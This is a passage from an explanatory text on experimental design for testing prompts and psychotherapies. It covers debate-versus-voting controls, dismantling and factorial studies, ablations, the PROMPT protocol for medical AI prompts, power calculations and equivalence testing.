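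In theory, the case for debate is stronger when the agents know different things. If every agent receives only the same question, no message can contain evidence about the answer that the question lacked. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this with information theory, but notes that messages may still help agents make better use of what they have. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) adds that peers' messages take up tokens that an agent could have spent on its own reasoning, so in its model voting is at least as good as debate unless the messages raise the limit on what the agent can achieve. Evidence that only some agents have could raise that limit. Qian reports that Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that a judge model that could not see a source article did better after hearing two debaters who could see it than when it answered directly. On tasks without this gap in knowledge, the results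 were mixed.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built an artificial task to test the same idea. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of six extra criteria that together favoured the right candidate. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, far more often than a vote over 30 independent answers with nearly the same token budget (1.0%). But it did worse than guessing (25%), debates with irrelevant messages (24.8%) and a single agent with all the evidence (92.5%). All five agents mentioned both of their extra criteria in only 6% of cases. Unequal information gives agents a reason to debate, but this small model mostly failed to pool it. When all the evidence can go into one prompt, debate should be compared with a single agent that sees all of it.

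Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because the strongest ones already score near the maximum on their tests. Large models could be tested on harder questions, but each control run would cost more. Until someone runs those tests, the null results apply only to plain debate among small and medium-sized models that share the same information.

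### How to choose a control

1. Write the claim in one sentence and name the specific ingredient. "Debate improves answers" is too vague to test. "Reading peers' arguments improves answers" names something that an experimenter can remove.
2. List the common factors that the package brings along, such as extra samples or a new answer format.
3. Build the control by taking out the ingredient and keeping the rest. For debate this gives a vote over independent answers, and a second control in which each agent revises its own answer without seeing the others'. A package with several ingredients needs more conditions than these.
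4. Fix the unit of budget in advance. To claim a gain, give the control at least as much.
5. Tune both sides equally. Someone who tries ten wordings of the debate prompt should try ten for the control.
6. If the claim is about mechanism, add a look-alike for the ingredient and measure the step that is supposed to produce the benefit.
7. Count blank, cut-off and unreadable answers on each side before comparing scores.

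A control that does worse than using no technique is probably flawed. In Hu and colleagues' GSM8K test, Ministral scored 90.7% with a single answer, 74.7% with a vote over three samples, and 79.3% with debate. Debate could therefore look like an improvement over voting, even though it scored below the single answer. The samples for the vote were generated with a more random setting than the single answer, and some contained garbled arithmetic or no answer. Hu and colleagues flagged the problem and drew no general conclusion from the result.

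Uneven rates of blank answers are another bad sign, and so is a control prompt that requires short answers when the technique's prompt does not. If a placebo beats the real technique, either the placebo contains something useful or the technique does harm, and an experimenter needs a further condition to tell which. A tie in a small test is also weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote with equal tokens, but the interval ran from 6.5 points behind to 3.5 ahead, so debate could still have a benefit large enough to matter to some users.

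The hardest fault to spot is trying more versions of the technique than of the baseline. A paper may report the best of twenty versions of its technique next to the only version of the baseline that anyone tried, and some of the technique's lead will be luck. Choosing the settings for both on one set of questions and scoring them on another removes the part of the lead that comes from luck.

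## Removing and adding parts

Most therapies and most prompting techniques have several parts, and one matched control can't separate the effects of each, so researchers usually test the parts one at a time. In a dismantling study, they compare the full package with the package minus one part. In an additive study, they compare an existing treatment with the same treatment plus one part. Both designs compare a larger package with a smaller one. They differ mainly in motive, since researchers who remove a part often suspect that it is useless and those who add one usually expect it to help.

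Both designs avoid much of the trouble with placebos. *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) quotes the psychologist T. D. Borkovec, who notes that the groups share everything except one element and that therapists hesitate less to deliver part of a real treatment than a session with no technique in it. A CBT therapist who leaves out one exercise can still work in earnest, so both groups can receive a bona fide treatment.

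### Three versions of one therapy

According to the theory behind CBT for depression, patients recover when they change deep-seated negative beliefs, called core schemas. In the therapy, patients also schedule worthwhile activities (behavioural activation) and learn to catch and question their automatic negative thoughts (cognitive restructuring). *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues, 1996) tested whether the therapy needs all three parts. The researchers randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to behavioural activation alone, behavioural activation with cognitive restructuring, or the full treatment, with about 50 patients in each group.

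The three groups did not differ significantly at the end of treatment. In a later paper on behavioural activation, Jacobson and colleagues add that the activation group avoided relapse as well as the full-treatment group did over the next two years. Many readers concluded that behavioural activation is the active ingredient of CBT, and the trial helped revive interest in purely behavioural treatments.

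The trial can't support that conclusion by itself. Three parts that can each be present or absent make eight possible treatments, and as Watkins and Newbold point out, the trial included only three.

| Behavioural activation | Cognitive restructuring | Work on core beliefs | In the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
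| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

Comparing the second row with the fourth gives the effect of cognitive restructuring for patients who also get behavioural activation and do no work on core beliefs. This is a simple effect, the effect of one part while every other part stays at a fixed setting. A main effect is the average effect of a part over all the settings of the others. Jacobson and colleagues would have needed all eight groups, four with cognitive restructuring and four without, to estimate its main effect. They couldn't estimate any effect of behavioural activation, because every patient received it.

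Several explanations fit the result equally well. Behavioural activation may produce the whole benefit. Each of the three parts might be enough by itself, so that the second and third had nothing left to improve. It may also be that no part matters much, and the patients got better because of time and a therapist's attention. Or the groups may have been too small to reveal a real difference. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) points out that if chemotherapy and radiation together worked no better than either alone against some cancer, nobody would infer that cancer treatment works through common factors. To draw that inference, researchers would need a group that received only the common factors.

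Later trials made one of the missing comparisons. Cuijpers and colleagues mention three that compared cognitive restructuring alone with cognitive restructuring plus behavioural activation, and patients who received both did better. This is evidence for an effect that Jacobson and colleagues could not have observed. Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019), in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT) in Severe Depression?*, describe a 2006 trial that suggested behavioural activation works better than cognitive therapy for severe depression, but note that nobody had replicated this.

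### The dispute over component studies

Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 comparisons from 20 component studies published in four journals between 1990 and 1999. If specific ingredients produced the benefits of therapy, the larger package should have won on average. Instead the smaller package came out slightly ahead, with *d* = −0.20 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.15), a difference that could easily be chance. The results also varied no more than expected by chance. They argued from this that the studies were not a mix of some that had tested an important ingredient and some that had not, and that an occasional positive result should count as a false alarm until someone repeated it.

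Bell and colleagues collected 66 studies with 3,244 participants, published between 1980 and 2010. They separated additive studies from dismantling studies, and results for the problem each therapy targeted from results for other outcomes, such as general well-being. The table gives the results for the targeted problems. A positive *d* means the larger package did better.

| Design | Time of measurement | Studies | *d* (95% interval) |
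|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | End of treatment | 34 | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) |
| Additive | Follow-up | 32 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) |
| Dismantling | End of treatment | 30 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Dismantling | Follow-up | 19 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |

Adding a part helped a little, and removing one made no detectable difference. The benefit of adding a part doesn't seem to come from extra time with a therapist. The average advantage at the end of treatment was 0.14 both in the 26 additive studies where the two groups had the same amount of therapy and in the other eight, where the added part came in extra sessions.

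Bell and colleagues suggest that researchers' expectations may explain some of the contrast between the designs. Ten of the dismantling studies removed the eye movements from EMDR, and many of these looked like attempts to debunk the eye movements. The designs also might not differ at all, because the two averages at the end of treatment differ by 0.13 and their standard errors imply a margin of about 0.15 either way.

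The choice of studies affects the result too. When Bell and colleagues re-analysed Ahn and Wampold's studies, counting each study once, the average was −0.08. Adding later studies from the same four journals produced a small but significant advantage of 0.09 for the larger package. The follow-up result is less certain. It falls to 0.24 without one outlying study, and Cuijpers and colleagues report that a re-analysis with methods designed for repeated measurements did not reproduce it.

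In a third meta-analysis, which Cuijpers and colleagues summarise, the full treatment had an advantage of 0.21 over the treatment with a part removed, across 16 component studies of depression. Only one of the 16 had a low risk of bias, and nearly all were far too small to detect the effect of one part. Cuijpers and colleagues also doubt whether such studies should be pooled. The eye movements in EMDR and the relaxation exercises in a treatment for back pain have little in common, and an average near zero could result from a few essential parts and many useless ones. Ahn and Wampold would reply that the results were too uniform for that. But they concede that their test of uniformity can miss real variation when the studies are small, and Bell and colleagues found an average of only 23 patients per group.

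Researchers have therefore moved somewhat away from Ahn and Wampold's conclusion, but not to the opposite one. Specific parts probably add something to some therapies, but component studies of this size seldom show which ones.

### Crossing two parts

A factorial design includes the combinations that a dismantling study leaves out. In the smallest version, an experimenter tests all four combinations of two parts, each present or absent. For example, a prompt for reading medical charts might include a rule that explains the chart's symbols, an instruction to check the answer before giving it, both, or neither.

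| | No checking instruction | Checking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 60% | 50% |
| **Rule** | 80% | 86% |

Each part has two simple effects:

- Checking without the rule: 50 − 60 = −10 points
- Checking with the rule: 86 − 80 = +6 points
- The rule without checking: 80 − 60 = +20 points
- The rule with checking: 86 − 50 = +36 points

The main effect of a part is the average of its simple effects. For checking it is (−10 + 6) / 2 = −2 points, and for the rule it is (20 + 36) / 2 = +28 points. The interaction is the difference between a part's two simple effects. It is always the same for both parts, here 6 − (−10) = 16 points for checking and 36 − 20 = 16 points for the rule. (Some textbooks halve this number.) In this example the checking instruction does harm when the prompt doesn't explain the symbols, perhaps because the model changes correct guesses to wrong ones, and helps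 when the prompt gives the model something to check against.

A researcher who dismantled the full prompt by removing the checking instruction would find that checking adds 6 points. A researcher who added the same instruction to the bare prompt would find that it lowers the score by 10. Both would be right about their own comparison, but either could mislead readers by calling the result "the effect of checking". The main effect of −2, the average of the two, could also mislead, because neither comparison shows an effect of that size. For someone who already uses the rule, the relevant effect is +6.

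A factorial design also uses its data efficiently. With 100 questions per cell, the main effect of the rule is estimated by comparing 200 answers with the other 200, and the same 400 answers are used to estimate the main effect of checking. Interactions are harder to estimate precisely, because with equal cells the margin of error on this measure of the interaction is twice that of a main effect.

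The number of cells doubles with every part, so seven parts need 128. Experimenters can run a chosen fraction of the cells, but then they can't separate some of the effects. For example, an experiment on three parts, A, B and C, might have only four groups: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. To estimate the main effect of A, an experimenter subtracts the average of the groups without A (B alone and C alone) from the average of the groups with it (A alone and all three). But B and C are either both absent or both present in the groups with A, while exactly one of them is present in the groups without it. The subtraction therefore also measures the interaction between B and C. Statisticians say the two effects are aliased. A good fractional design aliases the main effects only with interactions among three or more parts, which are usually small.

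### Factorial trials of therapy

Watkins and Newbold described a trial of this kind, IMPROVE-2, before its results were available. It divided an online version of CBT for depression into seven modules. Three came from behavioural theories: activity scheduling, functional analysis (identifying what triggers a habit and what maintains it) and absorption training (practising becoming immersed in an activity). Thought challenging and concreteness training (thinking about upsetting events in specific detail) came from cognitive theories. The last two, relaxation and self-compassion, were meant to help patients regulate their emotions. The design used 32 of the 128 possible combinations of modules, and each module appeared in 16 of them.

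In *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, Watkins, Newbold and colleagues (2023) reported outcomes for 767 adults on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Scores fell by an average of 7.8 points by the end of treatment and 8.6 points six months later, but the improvement hardly depended on which modules a patient had received. Six of the seven modules, including thought challenging, the best-known technique of the seven, had no significant main effect at either time. The largest difference for any of these six was 0.18 points.

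Absorption training was the exception. At six months, patients who had received it scored 0.54 points lower than the others (90% interval 0.11 to 0.97), although they had scored slightly higher at the end of treatment. This is weak evidence, because seven modules measured at two times make fourteen comparisons, and one or two of the 90% intervals should exclude zero by chance. Also, only 66% of patients completed the six-month follow-up.

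Watkins and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to spontaneous recovery, features that all the modules share, such as structure and making plans, and patients' expectations. The trial can't show how much each of these contributed, because all 32 groups received at least one module as well as written support from a therapist. The main effects also measure what a module adds to a package that contains, on average, three others. If modules can substitute for one another, each will seem to contribute little.

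*Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* (Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues, 2022) describes a Japanese full factorial trial of five app modules: self-monitoring, behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring, assertiveness training and problem-solving. Some students received no modules, only an introductory lesson, regular questionnaires and encouraging emails. After eight weeks every group was less depressed. The difference in depression between students with and without a given module ranged from −0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, and all the confidence intervals lay within 0.18 of zero, so large effects of any module are unlikely.

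Sakata and colleagues also measured the skills that the modules taught. Students who received cognitive restructuring or assertiveness training got better at those skills, but their depression improved no more than other students'. For the other three modules, the students may not have learned enough. Students spent an average of 27 minutes on each module, far less than a course of therapy. Their symptoms were also only mild, which left less room for improvement than in IMPROVE-2.

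*Long-Term Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Depression Prevention* (Nakagami, Uwatoko and colleagues, 2024) followed the trial's students for a year, including some who had few symptoms at the start, to see whether the modules protected them later on. Of the 1,301 who answered the final survey, 133 had had an episode of major depression. No module changed the risk significantly. The estimates ranged from a 15% reduction for assertiveness training to a 26% increase for self-monitoring. The intervals were wide (for assertiveness training, from a 40% reduction to a 20% increase), so this is much weaker evidence against an effect than the eight-week result.

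### Insomnia, where parts do differ

The evidence on therapy for insomnia is different. Furukawa, Sakata and colleagues (2024), in *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia*, combined 241 randomised trials with 31,452 participants. They listed the parts of each treatment and estimated each part's contribution with a component network meta-analysis, which treats a package's effect as the sum of its parts' effects. A trial of A + B + C against A + B estimates C, and a trial of A + C against B estimates A + C − B. With enough overlapping trials, a computer can solve for the separate effects, even though few of the trials isolated a single part.

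| Part | Estimated contribution to recovery |
|---|---|
| Sleep restriction (limiting time in bed to the time actually slept, plus half an hour) | Helpful |
| Stimulus control (going to bed only when sleepy, getting up when unable to sleep) | Helpful |
| Cognitive restructuring | Helpful |
| Mindfulness and acceptance | Helpful |
| Advice on sleep hygiene | No clear effect |
| Sleep diary | No clear effect |
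| Relaxation | Possibly harmful |

An in-person package with all four helpful parts did much better than in-person education about sleep. If 14% of patients recover with education alone, the estimate implies that about 47% would recover with the package. The parts also affected different aspects of sleep. Sleep restriction reduced the time patients lay awake during the night, stimulus control helped them fall asleep sooner, and cognitive restructuring improved their satisfaction with their sleep without clearly changing its timing. A theory in which everything works through hope and a good relationship would not predict this pattern.

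Furukawa and colleagues suggest that relaxation may do harm because relaxed patients stay in bed longer while awake, which works against sleep restriction and stimulus control. That would be an interaction, and their main analysis assumes there are none. When they allowed for interactions between pairs of parts, they found weak evidence of some and reached much the same conclusions. They call the results hypothesis-generating because the original trials weren't designed to detect interactions and only 9% of them had a low risk of bias. Participants were also randomised within each trial but not between trials, so the estimates depend partly on non-random differences between studies. IMPROVE-2 and the Japanese trial don't have that weakness. The contrast between insomnia and depression could therefore be due to differences in the methods as well as the disorders.

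### Five versions of one prompt

Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026) applied these designs to language models in *PROMPT* (Pre-registered Randomized Outcome Measurement for Prompt Testing), a protocol for testing prompts in medical AI. They criticize developers for usually comparing only whole prompts, which can hide a harmful component.

In their first experiment, Hu, Sandhu and Wasif used an eye-test chart with 61 letter Es, each pointing up, down, left or right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the direction of every letter. The full prompt described the task, fixed the output format and included the two components under test. One was a decoding rule for working out a letter's direction from its shape. The other was a "prohibited-reasoning block", an instruction not to reason freely before committing to an answer. The researchers wrote five versions of the prompt, which they call arms.

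| Arm | Decoding rule | Prohibited-reasoning block | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Full prompt |
| B | No | Yes | Matched control for the rule |
| C | No | No | Plain prompt without the surrounding structure |
| D | No | No | Surrounding structure alone |
| E | Yes | No | Rule without the block |

Arms A, B, D and E form a 2×2 design. Arm C is not part of that design and uses the sort of simple request a user might write.

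Before the main test, the experimenters fixed the prompts, images, correct answers, hypotheses, decision rules and random seeds for the trial order. They also published a hash of each prompt file, a short code that changes if any character in the file does. Each trial was a separate call to the model with no memory of earlier ones, and the scoring was blind to the arm. These precautions make it hard to adjust a prompt or hypothesis after seeing the results, and they cost little. Hu, Sandhu and Wasif estimate that a minimal run with five arms needs about 150 calls and costs about 15 US dollars.

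In the main study of 630 trials, the full prompt got 98.6% of the letters right and the plain prompt got 74.8%. The matched control, which kept the full prompt's structure but left out the decoding rule, got 50.1%. A developer who had compared only the full and plain prompts would have seen a gain of 23.8 points and might have credited the whole structure. But the structure without the rule lowered accuracy by 24.7 points, and adding the rule to it raised accuracy by 48.5 points (95% interval 43.2 to 53.7).

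The factorial extension, with another 1,050 trials, supported the same interpretation. Arm E, which had the rule but not the block, stayed within 2.3 points of the full prompt on all six types of E chart. It beat arm D, which had neither, by 85.2 points on charts where every letter pointed left, 90.0 where they pointed down and 46.7 where they pointed up. The active part was therefore the rule, which added task information, a common factor. The experimenters had assumed the block would make the prompt safer, but it added nothing measurable when the rule was present. There was little room for improvement, since the full prompt was within 1.4 points of a perfect score. In the arms without the rule, the block's effect varied, and removing it from arm B helped on one chart and hurt on another.

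The pattern of errors partly explains the low score in arm B. When the model was wrong, it answered "right", the direction an ordinary E points, 63% of the time. In four of the six types of E chart, all the letters pointed the same way, so a model that always answered "right" would score 100% on a chart if its letters pointed right and 0% if they didn't. The 50.1% is an average of charts the model read almost perfectly and charts on which it did very badly, so a different mix of charts would have produced a different average. The hundreds of trials were repeated readings of a handful of charts, so they are better evidence about those charts than about others.

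It is less certain why the structure did harm. Hu, Sandhu and Wasif suggest that it suppressed some makeshift method that the model uses when given a plain prompt. The model made similar errors in arm D, which did not ban reasoning, so the ban does not seem to explain the harm. Instructions written around a rule may also make less sense once the rule is removed. None of the five arms adds the rule to the plain prompt, which would show whether the structure is worth having at all.

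In the second experiment, the experimenters turned 16 breast X-rays to four orientations each and asked the model which way the breast pointed. The rule was now to find the chest wall and the nipple, which is harder than reading the shape of a letter. Accuracy was 73.4% with the full prompt and 59.4% without the rule, a difference of nine images out of 64. The interval ran from −3.1 to 29.7 points, and the difference fell just short of the 15 points the experimenters had required in advance, so they reported that the hypothesis was not supported. An analysis they added afterwards, which allowed for some images being harder than others, gave an interval of 3.5 to 24.6 points. The rule probably helps here too, but much less than with the letters.

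The prohibited-reasoning block may also have a different effect on these images. Where the breast pointed down, accuracy was 62.5% with the block and the rule, and 37.5% with the rule alone. The difference is four images out of 16, in one of four orientations, and Hu, Sandhu and Wasif treat it as a hypothesis to test. The experiment used one model, and one investigator marked the correct orientations.

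### What an ordinary ablation leaves out

Machine-learning papers often include an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a finished system, run the benchmark again and report the drop in the score. An ablation is a dismantling study and has the same limitations as dismantling studies in psychotherapy research.

An ablation measures each part's effect only in the presence of all the others. For the invented chart-reading prompt, the ablation table would list 86% for the full prompt, 50% without the rule and 80% without the checking instruction. A reader would credit the rule with 36 points and the checking instruction with 6, a total of 42. But together they add only 26 points to the score of the prompt with neither. The extra 16 points are the interaction between the two parts, which the total includes twice.

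Parts that duplicate each other cause the opposite error. A scaffold might have two error-checkers that catch the same mistakes, and score 80% with either or both but 70% with neither. The ablation table would show that removing either checker alone changes nothing, but someone who therefore removed both would lose ten points. Cognitive restructuring and behavioural activation may duplicate each other in this way, which is one reason the result of Jacobson and colleagues is hard to interpret.

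An ablation usually removes a part without replacing it. Removing a paragraph from a prompt also shortens the prompt, and may delete a formatting instruction or leave a later sentence referring to missing text. A neutral replacement would control for these side effects. PROMPT's matched control keeps the task description and output format, which is better than a bare deletion, but it doesn't replace the rule with similar-looking text. Experimenters can also restore a suspected ingredient to a scaffold that lost it, as Gringras did with the missing answer options in map-reduce.

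Many ablations run each version once. Models usually sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can score differently on a second run, and a one-point drop may be noise. Authors also choose which parts to remove, and they tend to choose the ones they invented. When testing a new debate method, they might remove the judge and then the roles, but never test whether the gain comes from the worked examples in every agent's prompt. They have also usually tuned the system with every part in place, so removing one is likely to hurt at first, even if a system designed without it would have done as well.

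For two or three short pieces of a prompt, a full factorial experiment tests only a few more combinations than an ablation and avoids the first two errors. A large agent scaffold may have ten parts, which make 1,024 combinations, and each run can be expensive, so researchers will have to test a fraction of them. A smaller check is to test each part twice, by removing it from the full system and by adding it to the bare one. If the two effects differ by more than noise, the part interacts with at least one other part. Some combinations can't exist, because a vote needs more than one answer and an exchange of arguments needs at least two agents. Watkins and Newbold advise choosing components that can be delivered independently. For debate, this means first fixing the number of agents and answers, and then crossing only the parts that can still vary, such as whether the agents see one another's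 reasoning and whether they have different roles.

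## Sample size and evidence of no difference

Many of the comparisons so far, of both therapies and prompts, showed no significant difference. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if two equally good methods would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (*p* < 0.05). When a difference is not significant, the methods may be equally good, or one may be better by too little for the experiment to detect. Researchers often ignore the second possibility. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims in abstracts that were based on non-significant tests, and 63% stated that there was no effect.

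Trials comparing therapies are often too small to detect a difference that would matter to patients. An experiment's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Cuijpers and colleagues put the smallest difference that matters to patients with depression at roughly *d* = 0.24. A trial needs 548 patients (274 per group) to detect it with 80% power, but trials comparing CBT with another therapy averaged only 52. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.79 or more. Its power at 0.24 is about 14%, so if one therapy were better by that much, about six in seven such trials would find no significant difference.

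Repeating a small trial doesn't solve the problem. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two non-significant results count as a successful replication, researchers can nearly always achieve one by keeping their samples small.

### How many trials to run

When each answer is right or wrong, a score is a proportion. To compare two proportions from independent trials, each arm needs

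*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected accuracies and *δ* is the difference to detect. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance threshold, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first bracket squared is 7.84. Near 75% accuracy, each arm adds 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to the second bracket, for a total of 0.375. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points therefore takes 7.84 × 0.375 / 0.02² = 7,350 trials per arm. Detecting 10 points takes 294 per arm. Halving the difference quadruples the sample, so detecting 1 point takes 29,400 per arm.

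Experimenters can usually manage with far fewer questions if they give both arms the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference in score on each question, which removes most of the variation due to some questions being harder than others. Questions that both methods get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If the methods disagree on a share *q* of the questions, *q* replaces the second bracket in the formula. With 10% disagreement, detecting a 2-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 questions.

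In such an experiment, there should be about 118 questions that only the better method gets right and about 78 that only the other method gets right. McNemar's test divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their sum. This gives 40/14, or about 2.9, which is above the 1.96 needed for significance.

The disagreement rate is the hardest number to guess in advance, so it is worth measuring in a pilot run. Two methods with nearly the same score can disagree on many questions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right.

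### Repeated runs and related questions

A model's score varies between runs on the same questions, and it also depends on which questions the experimenter chose. Running every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the variation between runs. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, averaging two answers per question instead of using one cuts the variance of the score by a third. Averaging four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

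Averaging helps more when the comparison is paired, meaning that both arms answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the smallest significant difference between typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. This difference was 11 points with neither pairing nor averaging, 8 points with only one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both.

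Repeated runs on the same questions, however, add less information than the same number of runs on new questions. If a model answers each question *m* times, and *ρ* is the correlation between its results on the same question, the effective number of independent trials is the total number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 100 questions with ten answers each and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. Different questions can also be related, for example when several concern one passage. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

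An experimenter can allow for grouping with a clustered standard error, which counts each group as one draw, or with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. The bootstrap has to resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does by keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The remedies are easy to obtain. *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone Python library for paired and clustered comparisons that uses only methods that are decades old.

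The amount of random error to allow for depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider uncertainty interval, so two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions in general. Adding questions also reduces uncertainty only to a limited extent when a claim extends to other scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed agent benchmarks that had each tested only a few scaffolds. They estimated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a ranking of models by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

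### Many comparisons

Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's version is less strict but protects equally well against false positives. It tests the smallest *p*-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With *p*-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the first three thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025, so Holm's method counts the first two differences as significant, while Bonferroni, which uses 0.0125 for all four, counts only the first.

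A stricter threshold requires a larger sample. With a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, the experiment that needed 1,960 questions needs about 3,330. Researchers can often use fewer questions by choosing one main comparison in advance and labeling the rest exploratory.

Trying many wordings of a prompt and reporting the best is also a form of multiple comparison. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This joint guidance recommends power analysis, several trials per question, reporting uncertainty, and using separate questions for tuning and for the final test. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final test. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that leaves 200 to 300, enough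 to detect a difference of five or six points if the two prompts' results disagree on 10% of questions. The guidance adds that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage. Detecting a 2-point gain requires a much larger final test.

### Testing for equivalence

An experiment can show that a difference is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST). The experimenter first chooses a margin, such as 2 points either way, then tests whether the true difference is above −2 points and whether it is below +2 points. If both results are significant at the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

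Combining this with an ordinary significance test, which uses the 95% interval, gives four possible results. The invented examples below compare a technique with its control on the same questions. They use a margin of ±2 points, the same margin used in a preregistered study of scaffolds and safety.

| Result | Questions | Only technique right | Only control right | Difference | 90% interval | 95% interval |
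|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 3,000 | 155 | 145 | +0.3 | −0.6 to 1.3 | −0.8 to 1.5 |
| Different | 3,000 | 210 | 90 | +4.0 | 3.1 to 4.9 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Both | 10,000 | 550 | 450 | +1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Undecided | 300 | 18 | 12 | +2.0 | −1.0 to 5.0 | −1.6 to 5.6 |

In the first row, the standard error is about √(155 + 145) / 3,000, or 0.58 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the 95% interval extends 1.96. A paper that reported only an ordinary test would list both the first and last rows as "not significant", although the technique in the last row might be worth 5 points. In the third row, the technique is almost certainly better, but by too little to matter if the margin is right.

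Undecided results are common. Singh's counts imply that, at a margin of 2 points, 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons were undecided, 379 showed a difference but not equivalence, 110 showed equivalence but not a difference, and 11 showed both. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro test, debate scored slightly lower than a vote, and that result was also undecided.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than showing a difference of the same size. In the formula for paired questions, *z*₁ becomes 1.645 because each test is one-sided, and *z*₂ becomes 1.28 because both tests have to succeed. With 10% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, this gives about 2,140 questions. Singh publishes tables of required sample sizes but uses 0.84 for *z*₂, which would give about 1,550 questions here and a power of only 60%. The sample sizes in the tables should be about 39% larger to reach the stated 80%.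 The figure of 2,140 assumes that the true difference is zero. If it is 1 point, the experiment needs about 6,200 questions.

### Choosing the margin

Almost any two methods count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and found performance equivalent in the two languages for all 12 models it could usefully test. Yet four of these models also differed significantly between languages, by up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may be acceptable for keeping puzzles within broad bands of difficulty, but a 4.8-point gain from a prompting technique would be well worth having.

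Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, advise basing the margin on the smallest difference that would change a decision or still support the theory. For debate, the margin might be the smallest gain that would justify paying for 3.4 times as many tokens, such as 2 points. A safety test may need a much narrower margin, because an increase of 2 points could double a failure rate of 2%.

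Some recent papers give reasons for the margin they chose. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models with similar results, because another group of models differed from them by 30 to 48 points. It repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters usually disagree by more than that. This reason is weaker, since raters' disagreements about single passages largely cancel out in an average, and a smaller average difference could still matter.

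When nothing else suggests an equivalence margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. But this gives small studies wide margins, so a finding of equivalence may rule out only very large effects. Having no margin is worse, and none of the 16 published claims Singh audited that a compressed model was as good as the original had stated one in advance.

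### When nothing fails

A scaffold that produces no failures in *n* independent trials may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

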